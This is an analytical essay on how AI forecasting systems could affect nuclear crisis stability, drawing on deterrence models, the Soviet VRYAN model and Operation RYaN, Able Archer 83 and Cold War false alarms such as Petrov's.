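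Putting Blue's and Red's movements on a single timeline would make it easy to see that each alert had followed the other side's. Blue could also announce in advance that it was dispersing its bombers for protection. Red might not believe this, since an attacker would say the same, but it would have another explanation for the movement to consider. The closest historical parallel is the Soviet war scare of the early 1980s, although only one side is known to have used a computer model.

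### The argument about "synthetic foresight"

Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, thinks generative AI would make such loops more dangerous. He distinguishes forecasting, or estimating what is likely, from foresight, or imagining what might happen in order to prepare for it. A generative system that simulates an enemy's intentions and attaches probabilities to them does both at once. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" and fears leaders will treat an imagined future as a prediction.

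He describes three ways this could weaken crisis stability. One is that planners get used to unlikely disasters. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity in the Taiwan Strait, planners may come to treat that response as normal, however unlikely it is. This is plausible, but strategists imagined nuclear wars in great detail long before generative AI, so it is unclear how much difference the software would make.

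Software may also put a confident label on an ambiguous act. In 2025 Iran retaliated for US strikes by attacking an American base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. Johnson writes that human analysts recognised the restraint, but that a generative system might have classified the attack simply as aggression. He doesn't report that any system did so. A language model with access to the news could perhaps have recognised the restraint too, and researchers could test this.

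The last is a feedback loop like the one between Blue and Red, in which simulations lead both sides to act and their actions then seem to confirm the simulations. Johnson adds that none of this is inevitable, and that AI could support restraint with suitable design and institutions.

He illustrates the argument with two invented crises. In one, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire gives an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but an admiral raises the alert level and disperses aircraft. China's own system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91 per cent. China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95 per cent. In the other, set in 2029, an Indian system classifies what may be a routine Pakistani exercise as nuclear signalling.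 India quietly disperses some forces, and Pakistan's system classifies this as preparation for a pre-emptive strike.

Stories like these can show that a chain of events is coherent and where someone could break it. In the Taiwan story, for example, an officer points out that diplomatic channels are still open, but nobody uses them. A government could make a rule requiring someone to do so. But the stories are not evidence of how often such a chain would occur. Johnson chose the 82 and 95 per cent figures, and he could as easily have written a story in which an admiral telephoned Beijing. He says he is not trying to predict events.

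He also wrote the scenarios with help from language models, including ChatGPT. He thinks these models lean towards escalation because they learn from books and articles that cover escalation far more than crises that ended quietly. If he is right, the same bias may have affected his scenarios. Repeated simulations, such as those in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), let researchers count the outcomes, but the counts apply only to the AI models tested.

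Johnson also mentions an apparently contrary result from a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024. Leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. He thinks such delays are likely to cause tension because commanders need to act quickly. That may be true of a commander whose forces are under attack, but a president considering a first strike because of a forecast would usually do better to delay.

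### When an attacker expects discovery

Warning can also prevent the attack it is meant to detect. Suppose a surprise attack is worth −40 to the attacker, but only −90 if the victim has already dispersed its forces. As before, peace is worth 0 and suffering a first strike −100. If the attacker thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the victim will notice the preparations and disperse, the attack is worth −80 on average, and the attacker's strike threshold rises from 40 to 80 per cent. This works only if the victim responds by protecting its forces. If the attacker expects a first strike in response, it has a new reason to strike sooner.

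Some historical evidence suggests that visibility reduces conflict. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examines reconnaissance satellites and disputes between states, using data from 1950 to 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke wrote that satellites appear to have made the world more peaceful because they make surprise attacks harder. But countries with their own satellites tend to be rich and powerful, which may deter attackers anyway. The evidence also comes largely from conventional disputes, in which an army takes weeks to assemble.

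Visibility doesn't always deter an attack, even a conventional one. Good Authority, a political science website, noted that Russia surprised Ukraine in 2014 by using soldiers without insignia, but argued that Russia could not hide a larger invasion. Russia still invaded in 2022.

Schelling thought mutual observation could be valuable for another reason. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their military forces from the air. Schelling distinguished an inspection system that catches a country planning an attack from one that lets a country with no such plan prove it. A country planning an attack will hide whatever it can, but one wrongly suspected will want to cooperate. It could, for example, fly its bombers where the enemy's radar was sure to detect them and turn them round in full view.

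Reassuring an adversary would be one of the better uses for AI surveillance. If Blue knew which signs Red's system relied on, it could deliberately provide reassuring ones. But a state planning an attack could learn to provide them too, so they would have to be signs that would hinder an attack, such as leaving bombers unfuelled.

Too much openness could also make a surprise attack easier. Schelling recalled that a hurricane had once immobilised a large part of the American bomber force. Knowing that such things could happen would have been far less useful to a Soviet attacker than knowing that one was happening that day. Similarly, a system that tracked every mobile launcher closely enough to prove that none was preparing to fire would also provide a list of targets.

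### Why good private information may not be enough

Two governments with nearly perfect information can still have reason to fear each other if that information is private, as Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) found in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. If both know exactly the same facts, lasting peace is possible as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The harm a surprise attack would do to its victim makes no difference in that case, because neither side expects one.

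In the model, each group sees its own slightly inaccurate signal of how much peace is worth. A group whose signal is only just good enough for peace has to worry that the other group's signal is a little worse and that the other will therefore attack, so it attacks first. A group with a slightly better signal has to worry about such a first strike, and the fear spreads to groups with even better signals.

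The result is a stricter condition for peace. Let P, F and S be the values of peace, striking first and suffering a first strike, as in Ellsberg's model, and let W be the value of both sides striking together. When the two sides are equally strong, peace can last only if

P − F > W − S

In words, peace can last only if each side would lose more by attacking a peaceful opponent than it would save by striking at the same time as a hostile one. Suppose P is 0, F is −40 and S is −100. If W is −70, the loss is 40 and the saving is 30, so peace can last. If W is −50, the saving rises to 50 and peace fails, although both sides would still much prefer peace to striking first.

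The striking part is that this condition holds even when the signals are almost perfectly accurate. Two governments could each have an excellent forecasting system and still fail the test, because neither would know exactly what the other's system had reported. Better accuracy on each side would not solve this, but information that both sides could see, and knew that both could see, might. (In the model the uncertainty concerns the value of peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel write that it would not matter much if it concerned the payoff from striking first instead. But their model contains no forecasts of attack, so applying it to them is an extrapolation.)

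In their model, if weapons are so destructive that both countries would lose almost everything in any nuclear war, it hardly matters who strikes first, so W and S are nearly equal and the condition is easy to meet. Moderately destructive weapons can be more dangerous, because they may hurt the side that strikes second much more than the side that strikes first. AI that could find hidden missiles would tend to put nuclear weapons in this more dangerous group.

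*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also links spirals of fear to the gains from going first. In its bargaining model, aggression on one side encourages aggression on the other if conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise it encourages the other side to back down. In the illustration above, backing down would make b negative. With a at 5 per cent and b at −0.5, the estimates would settle at about 3.3 per cent, below the baseline. Nuclear war would do enormous damage, so two countries with secure second-strike forces might well react to each other's alarm with caution. A forecasting system that assumed a spiral would then be wrong about both of them.

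### When better information weakens deterrence

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) studied a defender who wants to punish attackers but cannot be sure who attacked, or whether anyone did. They had cyberattacks in mind, since it is usually much easier to tell where a missile came from. They found that some improvements in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence, while others can weaken it.

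Reducing false alarms always helps deterrence, because punishment deters only if an attacker is more likely to suffer it than an innocent country is, and false alarms narrow that gap. The same reasoning applies to a forecast that could lead to a pre-emptive strike. Suppose a country strikes whenever its system raises an alarm. If the system catches 95 per cent of preparations and gives false alarms 1 per cent of the time, a rival lowers its risk of being struck by 94 percentage points by not preparing an attack. If false alarms rise to 20 per cent in a crisis, not preparing lowers the risk by only 75 points, and the rival still faces a 20 per cent chance of being struck.

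Detecting more attacks can backfire if the defender often blames the wrong country. In one example, Iran detects two-thirds of Israeli cyberattacks and can usually tell them from Saudi ones. It then improves its system and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust the signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating when it sees them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, which makes the signs of an Israeli attack less reliable too, and Iran eventually stops retaliating altogether. Israel had been attacking at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent, and both now attack at every opportunity.

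Blaming the wrong country for an intrusion into military computers could matter in a nuclear crisis, because a forecasting system might count the intrusion as a sign of attack. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Pentagon discovered hackers in its networks and at first blamed Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Pentagon even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

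A signal that only adds information can still weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States retaliates for many attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but that investigators cannot always find. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea was responsible, but failing to find it gives them more reason to doubt this. The United States therefore retaliates less often, and North Korea can take more risks. With the numbers in the example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

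The same reluctance could be an advantage in a nuclear forecast. Suppose analysts learned that a particular order usually goes out before a real attack. If they had not intercepted that order, empty piers and dispersed launchers would alarm them less, and a president would be less likely to strike in response. An adversary might then feel freer to bluff, but a bluff would be less likely to start a war.

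## The Soviet computer model that watched for a surprise attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had a computer model that scored the danger of an American nuclear attack, while Soviet intelligence officers searched the world for signs of one. The fullest account of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It relied heavily on defectors and other secret sources for information about events in Moscow.

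The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". RYaN, the same phrase without "surprise", was the intelligence operation that collected signs of an attack. Soviet officials and later historians have often used the two names interchangeably, so it can be hard to tell whether a document is about the model or the operation.

### How VRYAN scored the danger

The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. VRYAN went online in 1979. It held 40,000 pieces of data, each with its own weight, and about 200 KGB employees kept them up to date. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. According to the board, the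 Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

On VRYAN's scale, the United States always had 100 points. KGB experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike with a score of 60, though they would have preferred 70, and they regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

The figure meant that the KGB estimated Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power, not that there was a 45 per cent chance of attack. To draw a warning from it, analysts had to assume that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. VRYAN therefore came closer to measuring America's opportunity to attack than its intention.

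History gave little support to that assumption. The United States had not attacked in the 1950s, when it was much further ahead and some people in Washington argued for striking first. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the country, seems to have doubted the assumption himself. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war", according to a record cited in Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Andropov thought they wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. If he was right, a falling score was a reason to expect American pressure rather than an attack.

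To measure power, the KGB reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. A country's workforce and raw materials mattered greatly in that war because it lasted six years, but they would matter much less in a nuclear war that might be over in a day. If the Soviet economy fell behind while Soviet submarines stayed hidden, VRYAN's score could drop even though an American first strike had become no more attractive.

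The same evidence could produce quite different scores, depending on the weights. As an invented example, suppose the Soviet Union scores 60 on military factors and 30 on economic ones. If the two count equally, the total is 45, as it was in 1984. If military factors get three-quarters of the weight, the total is 52.5. If they get only a quarter, it is 37.5, which is below the critical level. The KGB could not learn which weights were right by adding another 40,000 pieces of data.

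### Why Soviet leaders felt exposed

Soviet leaders had practical reasons to worry about a surprise attack, apart from VRYAN's results. The board estimated that before the early 1980s Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised these figures to about 30 minutes and a little over 15. Late that year the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and by Soviet calculations a Pershing attack would leave Moscow about 8 minutes.

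The Pershing II could fly 1,800 kilometres, which was not far enough to reach Moscow from the planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500. If the KGB gave VRYAN the longer range, the model would have overstated the danger however well its software worked.

Most Soviet nuclear forces were also easy to catch unprepared, except the missiles in silos, about 95 per cent of which could launch within minutes. No bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally at sea. Moscow knew from a spy ring in the US Navy how well the Americans could track those at sea. Probably no more than three political leaders could authorise a response to an attack, and from late September 1983 the most important of them, Andropov, was gravely ill with kidney failure.

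The board described American computer simulations that approximated VRYAN. In these simulations, a Soviet Union hit by a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its military objectives. A Soviet war planner would have seen that as a disaster, but the remaining 1,500 or so warheads were far more than enough to destroy every large American city, so an American president would still have had very little to gain by attacking. A model that measured Soviet strength against Soviet war plans would have made an American first strike look more tempting than it was.

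The board suspected that the Politburo might have believed a computer about something so complicated, because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers and VRYAN gave them an apparently scientific number in place of a confusing argument. This is plausible, but the board cited no record of a leader saying that the score had changed his mind.

Miles found plenty of scepticism among people below the Politburo. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Moscow should be equally wary of its own systems. East German intelligence officers recalled earlier Soviet failures with computers. Doubts at this level do not refute the board's suggestion, but they show that automation bias was far from universal among the officials who worked on Soviet warning.

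### Operation RYaN and the demand for alarming signs

In May 1981 Andropov told a conference of KGB officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a history written for the CIA, reports that earlier that year the KGB had used a computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Andropov ordered the KGB and Soviet military intelligence to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. KGB stations abroad received their first instructions that November.

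The list of signs eventually grew to 292. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the East German secret police files that include it. Some signs were sensible, such as unusual activity around the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Others included full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, the removal of treasures from museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941, for which an entire country had mobilised. But about a third of American strategic forces were on permanent alert, so a president could have ordered a nuclear attack without mobilising the country.

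A long list also produces alarms by chance. Suppose each of the 292 signs looks abnormal in 5 per cent of fortnights for reasons unconnected with war. About 15 will then look abnormal in an average fortnight, and officers can truthfully report them all. Moscow needed to know how many to expect in peacetime to judge whether 15 was worrying. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that the KGB had ranked the signs, given them numerical weights or decided how many would indicate an attack.

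The KGB made matters worse by asking for alarming reports. In February 1983 it told its London station to report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYaN believed an attack was imminent, according to the board, but they sent what Moscow had requested. They usually left out sources and context. Their reports worried Moscow, which praised the officers and asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

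In March 1984, for example, the London station sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. Its officers had read about the exercise in a newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters singled out as especially interesting. Officers could have found a blood drive in almost any month, so this one was nearly worthless as evidence of war.

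The Americans supplied some misleading evidence themselves. The FBI told the board that US agencies had sometimes given double agents material that Soviet analysts could read as a sign of plans for a pre-emptive attack. Fischer describes American naval and air operations close to Soviet territory, some designed as psychological warfare. The KGB correctly saw these operations as threatening, even if it was wrong about what would come next.

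The best examples of the vicious circle date from 1984, after the most dangerous months are supposed to have passed. They are good evidence of how a demand for signs of an attack can produce those signs, but weaker evidence that this process had frightened the Politburo by November 1983. According to Schaefer and colleagues, East Germany, the KGB's most productive partner, did not begin collecting in earnest until 1985.

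Miles goes further and argues that RYaN in 1983 was little more than a research project. Its designers wanted a computer system that could combine all the signs, but they were still debating which signs to include. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions had yet to be made. This seems to contradict the board's account of a model that had been running since 1979. Miles and the board may be describing different programs, one that compared national power and another, still unfinished, that was meant to process reports from agents. The KGB's archives might settle the question, but they have never been generally open to scholars.

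Some of the people in charge saw the risk of false alarms. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that they had to avoid being deceived by the signs they were collecting. Wolf wrote afterwards that they needed to check constantly whether a development was really a crisis. The operation's monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, after the fear that had started it had faded. One report from September 1987, on signs of a sudden nuclear attack, covered plans to eliminate whole classes of nuclear missile.

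### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov dismissed the false satellite alarm, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, which Miles describes, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe, and when those failed to stop the invasion, it launched an all-out attack.

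Relations were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. Soviet officers also had reason to distrust exercises, since the Soviet Union had used one as cover for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Soviet war planners assumed that NATO might do the same.

NATO held Able Archer every year, and Soviet intelligence routinely watched it. But the 1983 exercise had new features. Headquarters tested a new way of sending nuclear orders, and the exercise simulated NATO forces moving from normal readiness through each stage of alert. The board heard that some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

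The Soviet response was unusually large. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Ordinary flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. The Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in previous years. Gordievsky later recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, although there had been no such alert.

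Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, knew that some Soviet air units had raised their alert level, but he recommended that American forces not raise theirs. The board called this a "fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. US intelligence did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise.

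Perroots came to believe that the danger had been serious, and his complaint in 1989 led to the board's study. Knowing so little may have helped him, though his decision is often cited as an example of good judgment. A faster warning system could have shown him the helicopters and the armed aircraft during the exercise. He would then have had a stronger case for an American alert, which Soviet officers would probably have noticed. More information would have reduced the danger only if it had included a reason for the Soviet alert other than a coming attack.

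### The dispute over the war scare

US intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984, and again in August, that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The agencies thought Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda intended to stop the new American missiles in Europe. Reagan was less sure. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) reports that in March 1984 he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether it was all "huffing and puffing". Nobody has found a record of the answer.

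The board thought the agencies had been far too confident, given how little they knew about how the Kremlin made decisions, and should have weighed rival explanations. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern hard to judge. It believed some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or retaliate for one. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger".

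Miles accepts that the period was tense but argues that nuclear war was never close. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Former Soviet officers and officials repeatedly told interviewers that nobody had expected an attack.

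Miles also argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, as the exercise reached its nuclear phase. Leaders who thought the exercise concealed a nuclear attack would hardly have ended the alert then. The board, however, reported that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert was evidently over by the 11th. If the board's dates are correct, this argument is much weaker.

The interviews are less conclusive than they look. Jones points out that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet commander, could not remember Able Archer but said he had considered Autumn Forge, the larger series of exercises that included it, among the most dangerous. Jones thinks Soviet intelligence did not know the final exercise by its own name, so forgetting the name proves little. That may be true of Akhromeyev, but Miles cites an East German military intelligence report on the 1981 exercise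 that used the name.

American memories were no more reliable. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the board that he did not remember hearing anything about Able Archer. But Miles cites a 1989 interview with McFarlane as evidence that the White House had deliberately kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to avoid alarming Moscow.

The evidence is strongest for a general fear of war. The KGB's annual reports confirm that it gave priority to detecting a surprise attack, and the Soviet armed forces made expensive changes that are hard to explain as propaganda. The navy, for instance, cut the time that submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from four hours to 20 minutes. There is much less evidence that the leaders thought Able Archer itself was a cover for an attack. That claim depends heavily on Gordievsky, who was in London and did not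 have access to the Politburo's information. No document made public so far shows that anyone in the Politburo proposed striking first in November 1983.

### What would have happened at 40

The board's study includes a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. Censors blacked out the words just before this claim, so readers cannot tell who made it or how certain that person was. The board found no connection between VRYAN and Soviet military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had decided what to do at any particular score. But it said the model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack "might be justified".

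An attack of that kind would have been closer to preventive war than to pre-emption. A score of 39 would have shown that the Soviet Union had fallen further behind, not that the Americans were about to fire. If Soviet leaders had treated falling behind as a sign of imminent attack, they could have started a nuclear war because of bad economic figures, even when there was no crisis.

Soviet officers' beliefs about nuclear war make this unlikely. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a Pentagon-sponsored study based on interviews with them. Nearly all of them said they had expected the United States to strike first, and for years their commanders had wanted the ability to pre-empt. But a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck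 first, and in 1981 the General Staff concluded that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. For leaders who accepted these findings, Ellsberg's strike threshold would have been very high.

The interviews also suggest that Brezhnev, Andropov's predecessor, renounced pre-emption in 1980. But the board's evidence describes a secret Warsaw Pact agreement of August 1981 that included a Soviet pre-emptive strike among its scenarios. A US nuclear war plan from the early 1960s also allowed for a pre-emptive attack after "unequivocal strategic warning" that a communist attack was coming. A monthly score of relative power could hardly have met that standard, but a frightened leader might not have applied it strictly.

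VRYAN's score was still low in 1984, at 45, yet by that autumn the alarm in Moscow was fading. The board suggested that this was because the expected attack had not come, RYaN had presumably found no solid evidence of one, and some of the most suspicious leaders had died or lost their jobs. Since the alarm faded despite the low score, there is good reason to doubt that the model controlled Soviet policy. It may have reinforced leaders' existing fears and then lost influence as younger leaders took over.

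The Soviet armed forces responded to their weakness mainly by making their weapons harder to destroy. In 1979 about a quarter of the strategic force was on mobile platforms likely to survive an attack, and the board expected the share to reach three-quarters by the late 1990s. This strengthened crisis stability, even though the fear behind it was exaggerated. Some other changes were more worrying. Submarines that can fire within 20 minutes are harder to catch unprepared, but they leave less time to discover a mistake.

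A modern AI system would have far better data than VRYAN. It could have been trained on data from the decades in which the United States was stronger and did not attack, so its forecasts might have contradicted the KGB's main assumption that Soviet inferiority meant danger. But if its designers had built in that assumption, better data would only have made its estimate of the inferiority more precise. The reports from London would also have been hard for it to assess, because a cable that did not mention its source would have looked much the same whether the source was a spy or a newspaper.

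The Soviet case does not show whether a forecast would push a leader to strike first. VRYAN did not estimate the chance of an attack within days, and nobody outside Moscow knows how seriously the Politburo took it. As far as the public record shows, the score never reached 40, so the leaders never had to decide how to respond if it did.

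## False alarms from 1979 to 1995 and why nobody launched

Officers who watch for missiles in flight can check their alarms, usually within minutes, whereas nobody could check VRYAN's score against a radar screen. The officers also get plenty of practice. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly two a week, when American officers had to decide whether a sensor had picked up a missile threatening North America.

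The officers discussed each case in a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels. If they could not rule out a threat, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This happened four times in those 18 months. Once a radar mistook a falling piece of rocket for a missile, and once a Soviet training launch seemed at first to be heading for the United States. Computer faults caused the other two. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

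### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display looked just like an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It appeared at NORAD's headquarters, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

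The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and people still often tell the story that way.

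Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, without the president. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, which showed no missiles. Officers there noticed that something was wrong within a minute, and a threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six, according to a declassified account released by the National Security Archive. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to rule out an attack. (A headline from the Archive has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". It has probably lost the word "no".)

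Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call from his military assistant, William Odom. Odom reported 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

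Gates heard this story from Brzezinski, who may have mixed up two alarms. Odom is on record as listening in on the Pentagon's warning call of 3 June 1980, which he called "eerie". The figure of 2,200 also seems to fit the June alarm better, because a faulty chip was changing zeros to twos then.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

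### The 46-cent chip of 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens also showed submarine-launched missiles.

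NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the mistake.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no launch, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. As a standard precaution triggered by the conference, a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was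 wrong.

Three days later NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared. Bomber crews started their engines again. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers resolved the alarm this time without a threat assessment conference.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the error and many more steps stood between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. But in 1985 Congress's auditors, the GAO, said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments are defensible, because no American leader was about to order an attack, but the Soviet Union might have noticed the bombers. When reporters asked at the time whether an American alert could set off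 a Soviet one, a US official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The repairs were fairly simple. NORAD changed the format of the test messages, added a display of outgoing warnings and told Strategic Air Command that, under most conditions, it should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers. NORAD also built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would have to test software on the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). False events were still occurring four years later, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

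### What Petrov did in 1983

Stanislav Petrov was commanding the Serpukhov-15 bunker on the night of 26 September 1983 when Soviet satellites reported an American missile, then four more, one after another. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) retells the story for a newspaper audience.

The new satellites viewed the edge of the Earth rather than looking straight down, which was supposed to reduce the number of natural features that looked like missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* notes that they registered reflected sunlight as missile launches that night.

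Petrov had learned in training that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he had no confirmation from radar. The lack of confirmation was limited evidence of a false alarm, because the older Soviet radars gave only about 13 minutes' warning and would have detected nothing for more than half of a missile's flight even in a real attack. Petrov was not certain, but he rang his superiors and reported a false alarm.

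An analysis on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) praises Petrov but disputes the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. The command centre of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would each have assessed it. At most, the General Staff and political leaders would have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate. The Soviet Union planned to launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

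If that is right, a report from Petrov that the attack was real would have moved the Soviet Union closer to being ready to launch, but would not have caused a launch by itself. It could still have done harm because, six weeks before Able Archer, it would have given frightened leaders another reason to expect an attack. Petrov did not know how they would respond, and it is still unknown.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

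In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. This was the only one of the four alarms that began with a real rocket.

Barrett writes that Russian officials apparently feared the rocket was a missile meant to explode high above the country and disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. That fear would explain why a single rocket got such high-level attention, even though one missile would be a strange way to start a nuclear war.

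By the usual account, Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The alarm ended within minutes, once the radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of no other false alarm that had led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider launching. That makes it more serious than Petrov's alarm in one respect, but it doesn't show how close Yeltsin came to ordering a launch.

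### How people recognised the false alarms

In 1979 and 1980, officers who could see the sensor data directly used it to recognize that the alarms were false. The faults were in NORAD's computers and communications, so the sensor data was good evidence that there was no attack. The 1979 alarm would have been much harder to resolve if every command post had received only NORAD's processed version, which showed a convincing attack.

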